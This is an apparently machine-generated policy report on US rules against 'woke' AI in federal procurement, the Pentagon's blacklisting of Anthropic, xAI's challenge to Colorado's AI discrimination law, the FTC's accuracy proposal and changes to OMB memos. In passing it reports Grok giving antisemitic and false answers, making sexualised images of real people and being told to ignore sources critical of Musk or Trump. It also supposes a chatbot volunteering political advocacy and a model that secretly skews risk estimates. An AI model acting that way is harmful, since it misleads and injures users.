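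Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She considered the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", as Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). The removal is incomplete because contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles if the government asks.

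The order and OMB's memo also still apply. A contract that relied on GSA's clause alone would require accuracy but not expressly require neutrality, although the order requires both. The agency would probably have to write a neutrality term itself, and different agencies could write it differently.

### What a vendor must show for one chatbot

Suppose that in November 2026 a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about retirement benefits. A software firm bids with a product built on a large developer's LLM. The firm writes the system prompt and connects the chatbot to the agency's published rules, but it did not train the model and cannot retrain it.

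The firm begins with the four items that OMB requires. It gets the acceptable use policy and system card from the developer, writes a guide for users, and sets up an inbox for complaints. Since the public will use the chatbot, the agency also asks for the system prompt and the results of a bias test. To test for bias, the firm might ask the model for the best case for raising the retirement age and the best case against it, then report whether the answers were equally detailed. It would repeat this with many pairs of questions. The firm must also disclose its own filters.

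If the contract contains GSA's clause, the firm takes on further duties:

- It must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and "best efforts" to vet subcontractors.
- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- If an update materially increases biased output or makes the answers less truthful, it has seven days to tell the government.

The last duty may be hard to meet because the firm may not know the developer has changed the model until the answers change.

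Suppose an agency employee asks the chatbot when a widow can claim benefits. The chatbot gives the right age but adds that Congress should raise taxes on the rich to protect the programme. The employee reports the answer. The firm then adds a system prompt instruction telling the chatbot to explain the rules and not recommend policy, and tests it on similar questions. If the problem stops, the agency has little reason to end the contract.

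If the firm refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract for default. On a $2 million order, GSA's cap would limit the firm's liability for decommissioning to $500,000. The firm would probably fix the problem, because editing a prompt costs far less.

The firm can therefore meet most of its obligations with documents and prompt repairs, without proving that the underlying model is neutral. It can also continue ordinary fairness work. For example, it could test whether the chatbot makes more errors when people ask in Spanish and correct any difference, which would make the answers more accurate without conflicting with either principle.

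### How the government has enforced the rules

OMB relies heavily on tests that vendors run on their own models. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has criticised this kind of testing. It has the same weaknesses as the AI companies' own studies of slant, and a good score can also help a vendor win a contract. The government could correct this by using its right to run its own tests, but agencies would need staff and a defensible standard, and GSA's clause provides neither.

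Grok was an early test of whether the administration would apply the principles to a model conservatives had favoured. On July 14, 2025, less than a week after Grok praised Hitler on X, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic and Google. In August a coalition of advocacy groups led by Public Citizen asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use. The groups argued that Grok's record of false and antisemitic answers breached the order's requirements for truth and neutrality.

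The following month, GSA signed an agreement to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each until March 2027. The groups complained again in early 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent.

The complaint was strong on truth-seeking, because a model that questions the death toll of the Holocaust is not prioritizing historical accuracy. It was weaker on neutrality. xAI had published Grok's instructions to distrust the media and not avoid politically incorrect claims, so it could invoke the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find out about. Grok looked up Musk's opinions, but no written instruction required this, so xAI could deny intending it. The company also corrected both faults quickly, and the order gives vendors time to make corrections.

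Procedural limits also made the order hard to enforce against Grok. Contract terms became mandatory only with OMB's December memo, after the Pentagon and GSA had both made their agreements with xAI. The order also creates no right that outsiders can enforce in court, so the groups could petition OMB but could not sue under the order to have Grok removed. The administration could still have chosen a different supplier. Its decision to offer Grok across the government two months after the Hitler posts makes it hard to believe that officials were applying the principles strictly to every company.

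No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because a model violated the Unbiased AI Principles. Vendors may have complied, or agencies may have checked little beyond the paperwork. The rules are also new, and GSA's clause has been in force for less than two months. The government took its most serious action against an AI company under a different law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

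In early 2026, officials extended the word "woke" to Anthropic's limits on military use of its model, Claude. The company had relaxed its terms for national-security work but still prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. In the same directive, he declared that DEI had no place in the department and ruled out models whose ideological tuning made their answers less truthful.

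Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

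The disputed limits had nothing to do with fairness between groups or the political slant of Claude's answers. People on the left or right could support or oppose them; a conservative who distrusts government surveillance, for example, could support them. The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic could answer that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. Calling the limits "woke" does not help decide between these positions.

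Two courts reviewed the dispute because the Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes, and they reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California held that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges found, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk under a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security.

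Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling for the Pentagon stands unless the full court changes it.

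### Choosing a product or changing the market

The case for the purchasing rules is that the government is a customer, and agencies routinely specify what they buy. Under the order, the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. A chatbot that answers citizens on an agency's behalf should not campaign for a party at public expense. Opponents of Trump's order would presumably object if a benefits chatbot searched Musk's posts before answering. A purchasing rule may also avoid some of the First Amendment problems of directly regulating every company's outputs.

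Supporters can add that earlier presidents used contracts for social aims. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate and to take affirmative action in employment. The order stayed in force, with amendments, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anyone who accepted Johnson's order cannot consistently object to every use of purchasing power to influence companies, but they can still object to a vague requirement, because a contractor can count the people it hires much more easily than it can establish whether a chatbot is ideological.

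Opponents worry mainly that the rules will affect people who never use a government chatbot. Training a model is expensive, so developers usually sell the same one to everyone. The order covers how a model was developed as well as how it behaves inside an agency. If a company changes its post-training to satisfy federal buyers, private users get the changed model too. Because the rules do not define ideological content, a cautious company might remove more than the rules require, including useful tests for stereotypes.

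A company can often avoid this by giving the government a different system prompt. xAI's business version of Grok, for example, ran without the instructions that had pushed the public version to the right. Under OMB's memo, vendors can also offer adjustable instructions and filters as evidence of compliance. A separate prompt costs little, so a federal contract need not change what other users see. Retraining is more likely if officials keep finding faults that a prompt cannot correct.

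The direct financial pressure has been small so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered agencies their chatbots in 2025 for a dollar or less. If GSA's cap on decommissioning costs applied to a 42-cent order for Grok, xAI would owe at most about ten cents. These companies probably wanted larger contracts later and the government's goodwill. The action against Anthropic, taken without any finding that Claude had violated the Unbiased AI Principles, showed how much losing that goodwill could hurt a company.

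The October clause reduces the pressure by requiring reasonable efforts at accuracy instead of neutrality. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that it offered "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the earlier drafts, but could still allow an official to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A later administration could instead apply that phrase to a chatbot that volunteers criticism of affirmative action.

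## Whether anti-discrimination law forces AI to give false answers

The purchasing rules apply only to AI that federal agencies buy. The Trump administration has used a different argument against state AI laws, based on disparate impact. It argues that if a state penalises AI companies whose systems produce worse results for one race or sex, a company will avoid the penalty by adjusting the outputs until the results look more equal. If the original outputs were accurate, the adjusted ones must be less accurate, so the state has in effect ordered the company to give its customers false answers.

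The administration has made this argument against Colorado and in a proposed policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices. Fear of liability can lead a company to distort a sound prediction, but disparate-impact law does not generally require this, since it allows practices that have a sufficient justification.

### Two executive orders

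On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, on the grounds that such rules push businesses to balance their results by race. It also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. Trump could not repeal the statutes by executive order. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, for example, and workers can still sue under that law.

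The administration applied the same reasoning to AI later that year. Congress had declined to stop states from regulating AI, with the Senate voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". According to the order, the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results".

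The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". That wording implies the outputs were truthful before the state intervened, which is often the point in dispute.

### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence an important decision about someone's education, job, loan, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

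Developers also had to tell the businesses using their systems about those risks, how they had tested for them and what they had done to reduce them. They had to publish a summary on their websites. A developer that learned its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Businesses using the systems had to adopt risk-management policies and assess the systems' effects. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

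The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. On the natural reading of "unlawful", a statistical gap alone would not break the law, because existing law excuses a gap that a business can justify. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) interprets the definition more broadly, as covering "raw statistical imbalances".

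Critics also objected to an exemption for using AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A university could rely on it when choosing where to advertise a course, but it does not obviously cover the choice of whom to admit. It might still let an employer consider race when deciding whom to invite to apply, which gives people who oppose all racial preferences a reason to object.

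Colorado's leaders had doubts about the law well before xAI sued. Polis signed it "with reservations", partly because it regulated results "regardless of intent". In August 2025 the attorney general, Philip Weiser, called it "really problematic", and the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. On March 17, 2026, a working group that Polis had convened proposed removing the requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

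### xAI's free-speech claim

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, making six constitutional claims. Its main claim is that building a model is a form of speech. Developers choose the training text, write model answers, instruct the people who rate responses and draft the system prompt. xAI illustrates this with basketball. A developer in Oklahoma City could train a chatbot to call the local star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the best player in the sport, even if the original training text favoured Denver's Nikola Jokić.

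xAI argues that if such choices are speech, Colorado cannot make a developer change them to suit the state's views on fairness. Reducing disparate impact would mean altering the training data or the model. One published method adds "she worked as an engineer" to the training data wherever "he worked as an engineer" appears. xAI also argues that its users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers, and that the diversity exemption shows Colorado favouring one viewpoint over another.

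The claim is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others. An answer to a question about the history of racism resembles an article or a book. A score that a bank uses to refuse a loan is closer to conduct, and the state can regulate discriminatory conduct even when it involves words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court noted that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct rather than speech, even though it can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, likewise considers some uses of AI protected speech and others not.

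xAI can answer that it sells a general-purpose model and cannot know how each customer will use it. The 2024 law covered any content used as a basis for an important decision. xAI says that this would include a spreadsheet of job applicants' names, law schools and grades, although making the spreadsheet involves no judgement about anyone. Faced with so broad a rule, a developer might make all of its model's answers more cautious, including answers to people who are only curious.

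The complaint is hard to reconcile with the administration's claim about false results. xAI describes Grok as answering to "only evidence and reason", but also writes that developers make "important value judgments at every stage". If they do, a model's original answer already reflects its developer's choices. Colorado might still have no right to change those choices, but a changed answer would not be false merely because it differed from the original.

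### The Justice Department's equal-protection claim

On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The department left the free-speech claims to xAI and relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

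The Justice Department made two arguments in its complaint, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains. The first was that Colorado compelled discrimination by making companies liable on "statistics alone". The department argued that a company that found a racial gap would adjust its system by race to close it, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The second argument was that the diversity exemption authorised discrimination.

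PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports that the department's own example involves making an algorithm more favourable to white people. Where places are limited, as in hiring or university admissions, helping one group necessarily hurts another.

Supreme Court decisions offer some support for this concern. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Court ruled that this was illegal racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An AI company that changed its scores by race only because it feared a lawsuit could face a similar ruling.

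But companies can often reduce a gap without treating anyone differently by race, for example by choosing an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The department could reply that choosing a model because of its racial results is itself a racial decision. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act while warning against racial quotas, so it evidently thought a business could comply without them.

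The equal-protection claim also doesn't depend on any output being false. A law that compelled racial preferences might be unconstitutional even if every prediction stayed accurate. The department nevertheless combined the two ideas in its press release (Justice Department, 2026), in which Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate condemned laws that "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias".

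### The halt to enforcement and the new law

The court has not ruled on any of these claims, but it did halt enforcement of the law. Accounts of the halt differ. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes an order blocking the attorney general from enforcing it, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce it against xAI.

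On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser to halt enforcement of the law (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). Under the order, Weiser may not start an investigation or other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. This protection extends to companies other than xAI and also applies to any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

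Colorado soon passed one, Senate Bill 26-189. The House approved it by 57 votes to 6 on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Instead, it requires disclosures and gives rights to people affected by automated decisions. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. Moriarty writes that the law makes existing federal and state civil-rights laws the standard for judging bias.

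It also defines the systems it covers differently. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that, to be covered, a system must process personal data and "materially influence" an important decision. The 2024 law covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, whether or not it processed personal data.

The lawsuit probably put pressure on the legislature, but it cannot be the only reason for the change. The governor's working group had proposed dropping the duty three weeks before xAI sued, and business groups had opposed the law since 2024.

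xAI's suit remains open but paused. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the new law to ask for an injunction, and it can amend its complaint to address that law. The docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated on November 16, 2026, lists no such request. The last entry, from October 2, concerns a lawyer's withdrawal. Unless the court acts first, the new law will therefore take effect in January while the attorney general is still unable to enforce it.

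### How undisclosed steering would deceive consumers

The FTC released its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The agency's two commissioners, neither of them a Democrat, voted for it. By then Colorado had replaced the law that Trump attacked in his order.

The proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) sets out the FTC's long-standing three-part test for deception. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement, omission or conduct is likely to mislead, the consumer is acting reasonably, and the matter is important enough to affect the consumer's decision about the product.

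The FTC first cites how companies market their products: xAI describes Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". It concludes from such claims, and from the fact that AI systems are sold as tools for solving problems, that consumers reasonably expect them to aim for accurate answers. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC also cites a finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further checks more than 90% of the time. This suggests that people trust chatbots, but it doesn't show what they believe about developers' aims.

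The FTC argues that a company may deceive these consumers if it secretly steers its system towards a different aim. Its main example is a developer that trains a model to give "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question" to correct supposed historical injustices. Section 5 would apply whether the company was trying to advance its own politics, respond to public pressure or obey a state law.

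Steering is legal if the company discloses it well enough. A notice hidden in the terms of service, or shown once and then left in the fine print, would not be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be. The FTC also accepts that AI systems balance accuracy with aims such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

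A company does not break the law, however, when its LLM invents a court case because of technical limits. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) adds that the company might still break the law by understating how often such errors occur.

The distinction makes sense in principle but is hard for an outsider to apply. In its complaint against Colorado, xAI cites a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to refuel a car. Only Grok answered "Drive". xAI implies that the other three had "some form of eco-bias", but they may have failed to account for the car needing to be at the pump. An investigator who saw only the answers could not tell which explanation was right.

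The FTC has apparently not finalised its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and there has been no public sign of a final version since. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads existing law. To punish a company, the agency would still have to prove deception in a particular case.

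### Testing the argument on a loan

Suppose a software company sells a bank a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 10%. It finds that it is refusing 30% of black applicants and 18% of white applicants, and that the gap has two causes.

One cause is that the model adds risk for anyone who has moved house in the past two years. The bank's records show that recent movers repay as often as similar people who did not move. Removing this factor makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the gap. Disparate-impact law would encourage or require this change, which would not give anyone a false answer.

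The other cause is debt. In this example, black applicants more often have large debts compared with their income, and people with such debts do default more often. The bank can defend using this information because avoiding bad loans is a legitimate purpose. It would lose that defence only if another method served the purpose equally well with a smaller gap. If an applicant's real risk is 12%, the law does not require the software company to report 9%.

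A nervous company might report 9% anyway, because a regulator can easily see a racial gap, while the company may need years in court to prove that the gap is justified. If the company kept the change secret, the bank would approve the loan without knowing the real risk. The FTC would then have a good case, because the company promised an estimate of risk and supplied something else. The case would be just as good if the company had lowered the number to help the bank sell more loans.

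The company could instead report 12% and let the bank decide whether to lend. The bank might raise its cut-off to 13% for everyone and accept more defaults. The estimate would still be true, because a decision to lend is not a statement about risk. If the bank raised the cut-off only for black applicants, the estimate would still be true, but the bank would be treating applicants differently by race. The Justice Department's objection would then apply, but the FTC's would not.

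Colorado's 2024 law required developers to tell businesses such as the bank what they had done to reduce the risk of discrimination, so the company that secretly reported 9% would probably have broken state law as well. The law required much of the disclosure that the FTC says could prevent deception. xAI's suit also challenges those disclosure duties, arguing that they compel speech.

### Whether the FTC can override Colorado's law

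The FTC Act does not expressly override state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) instead relies on the principle that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It argues that a state cannot require a company to deceive people when federal law forbids deception.

The disclosure exception weakens this argument. A company can comply with both laws by adjusting its system to satisfy Colorado's and clearly telling its customers that it has done so. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, concludes that state AI laws don't usually make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

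That leaves a broader kind of conflict, in which a state law gets in the way of Congress's purposes even though companies can obey both state and federal law. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, notes that courts have narrowed this doctrine. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty thinks the FTC avoided the question by never saying outright that any particular law conflicts with the Act.

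The FTC has an even weaker case against the new Colorado law. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the state had "materially revised" the law but maintains that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It cites a section that it reads as making AI companies liable for discrimination that results when customers use their products. But a company can be liable for unlawful discrimination without being forced to falsify anything, as the loan example shows. Existing civil-rights law already prohibits much of the same discrimination, and the FTC has not explained why Colorado's version would force companies to deceive people.

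### Free-speech objections from left and right

Groups that disagree about Colorado's law oppose the FTC's proposal. Cato, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the administration that state laws on AI bias interfere with developers' speech. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, worries that companies will face a patchwork of state rules, and reports more than 1,800 pending AI bills across the country. Both still oppose the FTC's solution. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) calls it "algorithmic speech policing" and asks Congress to write a national framework instead.

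The Cato Institute points out that the FTC's earlier deception cases involved promises that someone could check, such as that a product prevents disease or has no hidden fees. "Truth-seeking" is much vaguer. Cato asks whether the FTC could also have punished Fox News for its old slogan, "Fair & Balanced". It notes that the agency made a similar argument in February 2026, warning Apple that the selection of stories in Apple News could deceive users.

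Fentonmiller (2026), a former FTC lawyer, observes in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. In Moriarty's view, the proposal also strains the FTC's own precedents. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the commission refused to treat silence about a danger as deceptive merely because selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The AI proposal relies on a similarly broad implied promise, that a chatbot has no hidden political aims.

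Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue in joint comments that the FTC cannot simply compare a "steered" model with a neutral original. They say training has no purely factual stage for a developer to return to, because developers have to choose sources and decide what a good answer looks like. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, a post about those comments, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

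Free Press, an advocacy group on media policy, also defends disparate-impact law itself. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) describes redlining, the practice by which housing agencies and lenders denied mortgages in neighbourhoods where people of colour lived. A model that learns from such lending records can repeat the pattern without anyone intending it, and people often discover this by comparing results by race. Correcting the model is no more deceptive than correcting any other error. This answers the claim that fairness corrections always reduce accuracy, but it does not address the worry that a company might secretly change an accurate estimate.

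Most of the free-speech objections draw on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social-media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own rules. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) quotes a passage in which the Court added that governments should not try to correct what they see as bias in private speech, and should leave that judgement to speakers and audiences.

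The case helps AI companies but doesn't settle their rights. It concerned companies that arranged posts written by people, while a chatbot produces new text that no employee has read. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the constitutional protection might be weaker where a company leaves the judgement to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

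If *Moody* protects a developer's choices, it limits the federal government as well as Colorado. xAI's argument that training a model is speech would also protect a rival that wanted to build a progressive chatbot. The administration therefore has trouble using that argument against Colorado while the FTC investigates companies for ideological steering. This may be one reason the Justice Department made only an equal protection argument.

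### The best case for the FTC

The FTC's best defence is that it would regulate what companies claim about their products, not the opinions their chatbots express. Moriarty, although critical of the proposal, reads it this way. A company could sell an openly progressive or conservative chatbot as long as it did not present the chatbot as neutral. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising, so a company that lied about a paid product could not rely on a newspaper's right to take sides.

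Consumers can also have an interest in knowing when a product serves a hidden aim. If a navigation app promised the fastest route but secretly sent drivers past shops that paid for the traffic, few people would call it censorship to ban this. Gemini's pictures are comparable, because Google did not tell users when it was varying the people in them. A notice that Gemini had changed the request would have let users decide whether to trust the picture.

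The same principle would apply to conservative products. For example, xAI promoted Grok as truth-seeking, but an early version was instructed to ignore sources critical of Musk or Trump. Users could see this instruction by asking for the system prompt, but the FTC considers even a notice in the terms of service too obscure, and the instruction was arguably harder to find. If the FTC objected to it as readily as to a hidden instruction about equity, the charge that the agency punishes only progressive views would be much weaker.

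The FTC's proposal gives little assurance that the agency would do so. Its examples mostly concern equity, disparate impact and historical injustice, and it has no test for when an answer is distorted. To prove deception, the FTC would have to examine a model's answers as well as its advertising, and decide which answers departed from the truth for political reasons. Cato asks how officials would treat a chatbot that consistently favours one view but supports it with strong evidence. It also warns that ordinary safety measures could count as steering. Anthropic, for example, redirects some potentially dangerous questions from its Fable 5 model to less capable models.

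A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The FTC could act when a company makes a specific, checkable claim, such as that its credit model reports unadjusted estimates, and internal records show the claim is false. That would cover the company that secretly changed 12% to 9%, whether to avoid a discrimination suit or to sell more loans. The FTC would not have to decide which account of American history is ideological, and Colorado could keep its law.

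## What happened to fairness in government standards, research and AI oversight

The courts have not decided whether Colorado may regulate biased AI, but the Trump administration could change federal programmes without a court ruling. Since January 2025 it has revoked the main presidential order on fairness in AI, removed the word "equity" from the rules on how agencies use AI, and told the government's standards institute to take DEI out of its guidance. Many protections survived, including testing before use and a chance to appeal, partly because Congress and Trump had called for them before Biden took office.

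### What Biden's order required

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, issued on October 30, 2023, made equity and civil rights one of eight principles for federal AI policy. Much of the order's civil rights section dealt with applying existing law. The Attorney General had to coordinate enforcement against AI-related discrimination and report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software and targeted advertising could break the law.

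Other parts went beyond existing law. The health and agriculture departments had to help states analyse whether automated benefit systems achieved "equitable" outcomes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had to support a "diverse AI-ready workforce". People could object to these goals and still want the government to enforce discrimination law. Showing that a contractor broke employment law is also much easier than showing that a benefits programme's outcomes are equitable.

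Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179*, which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new order defines "artificial intelligence" but not "ideological bias", and Government Technology, a trade magazine, noted that the meaning was unclear. An official could decide that a test for racial gaps in a model's errors removes bias, or that the test serves a social agenda.

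Revoking Biden's order did not cancel the actions agencies had already taken under it, as Brookings points out. Trump's new order therefore required officials to review all those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". OMB had 60 days to revise the most important one, a memo on how agencies use AI.

### The two memos compared

OMB's March 2024 memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to apply a set of minimum practices to their AI or stop using it. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced it on April 3, 2025, so the fairness duties were in force for only about four months. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI except in national security systems and some research.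 The later memo against "woke AI", M-26-04, deals only with buying LLMs.

| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI under the strictest rules | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing before use | Must include a comparison of performance across demographic groups | Must reflect real-world outcomes, with no required comparison of groups |
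| Data on protected groups | Agency records its use and should check for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race | Agency records its use, with no mention of proxies |
| Correcting problems | Agency reduces disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity | Agency makes "appropriate mitigations" |
| Monitoring during use | Separate duty to look for discrimination | General duty that includes possible violations of civil-rights law |
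| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilot projects |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Consultation | Affected communities, including underserved ones | Users and the public, where appropriate |
| AI that fails the minimum practices | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |

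The most detailed comparison is *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). Friedler is not a neutral observer, having worked in Biden's White House and contributed to M-24-10. Even so, the article emphasizes continuity more than change. Both memos use the same definition of AI and require each agency to have a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses. Under both, the basic penalty is that an agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

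The new memo, M-25-21, has roughly 9,700 words, down from 14,700 in M-24-10, and no longer uses the words "equity" and "bias". Some of the cuts may have been just editing. For example, M-24-10 had one monitoring duty for all risky systems and another for discrimination, and the second looked redundant once OMB had merged the two categories. But Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably meant to weaken the duty to correct problems. M-24-10 covered harmful bias whether or not it was illegal, while M-25-21 mentions only unlawful discrimination.

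Officials also now consider fewer practices unlawful. In his April 2025 order, Trump declared that disparate-impact liability conflicts with the Constitution. An agency that takes this view could find a large racial gap in a model's errors and conclude that nothing needs correcting.

The administration had less freedom to remove the rest. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI that covers civil rights. Trump also signed an order on trustworthy government AI near the end of his first term, and neither he nor Biden revoked it. M-25-21 still lists fairness among the risks agencies must consider, along with outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". Both parties had supported this part of fairness work before the "woke AI" controversy.

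### What an applicant would notice

Under M-24-10, an agency that used a model to help decide who got a disaster loan had to check whether the model made more mistakes about black applicants than about white ones. It also had to tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the decision and, where practicable, let applicants ask for a human to decide instead. The agency could drop the human option if it showed that this would be less fair, so the Biden administration accepted that a model may discriminate less than a person.

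Under M-25-21, the agency must still carry out seven minimum practices for the same model:

- test it before use;
- write an impact assessment, which someone who did not develop the system must review;
- monitor it for harmful effects;
- train the staff who use it;
- keep people accountable for its decisions;
- offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

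The agency no longer has to compare results by race or tell rejected applicants about the model. Rejected applicants may be able to appeal, but those who don't know a model was involved have little reason to ask whether it made a mistake. M-25-21 doesn't prohibit the comparison, and a careful agency might still make it as part of its ordinary testing.

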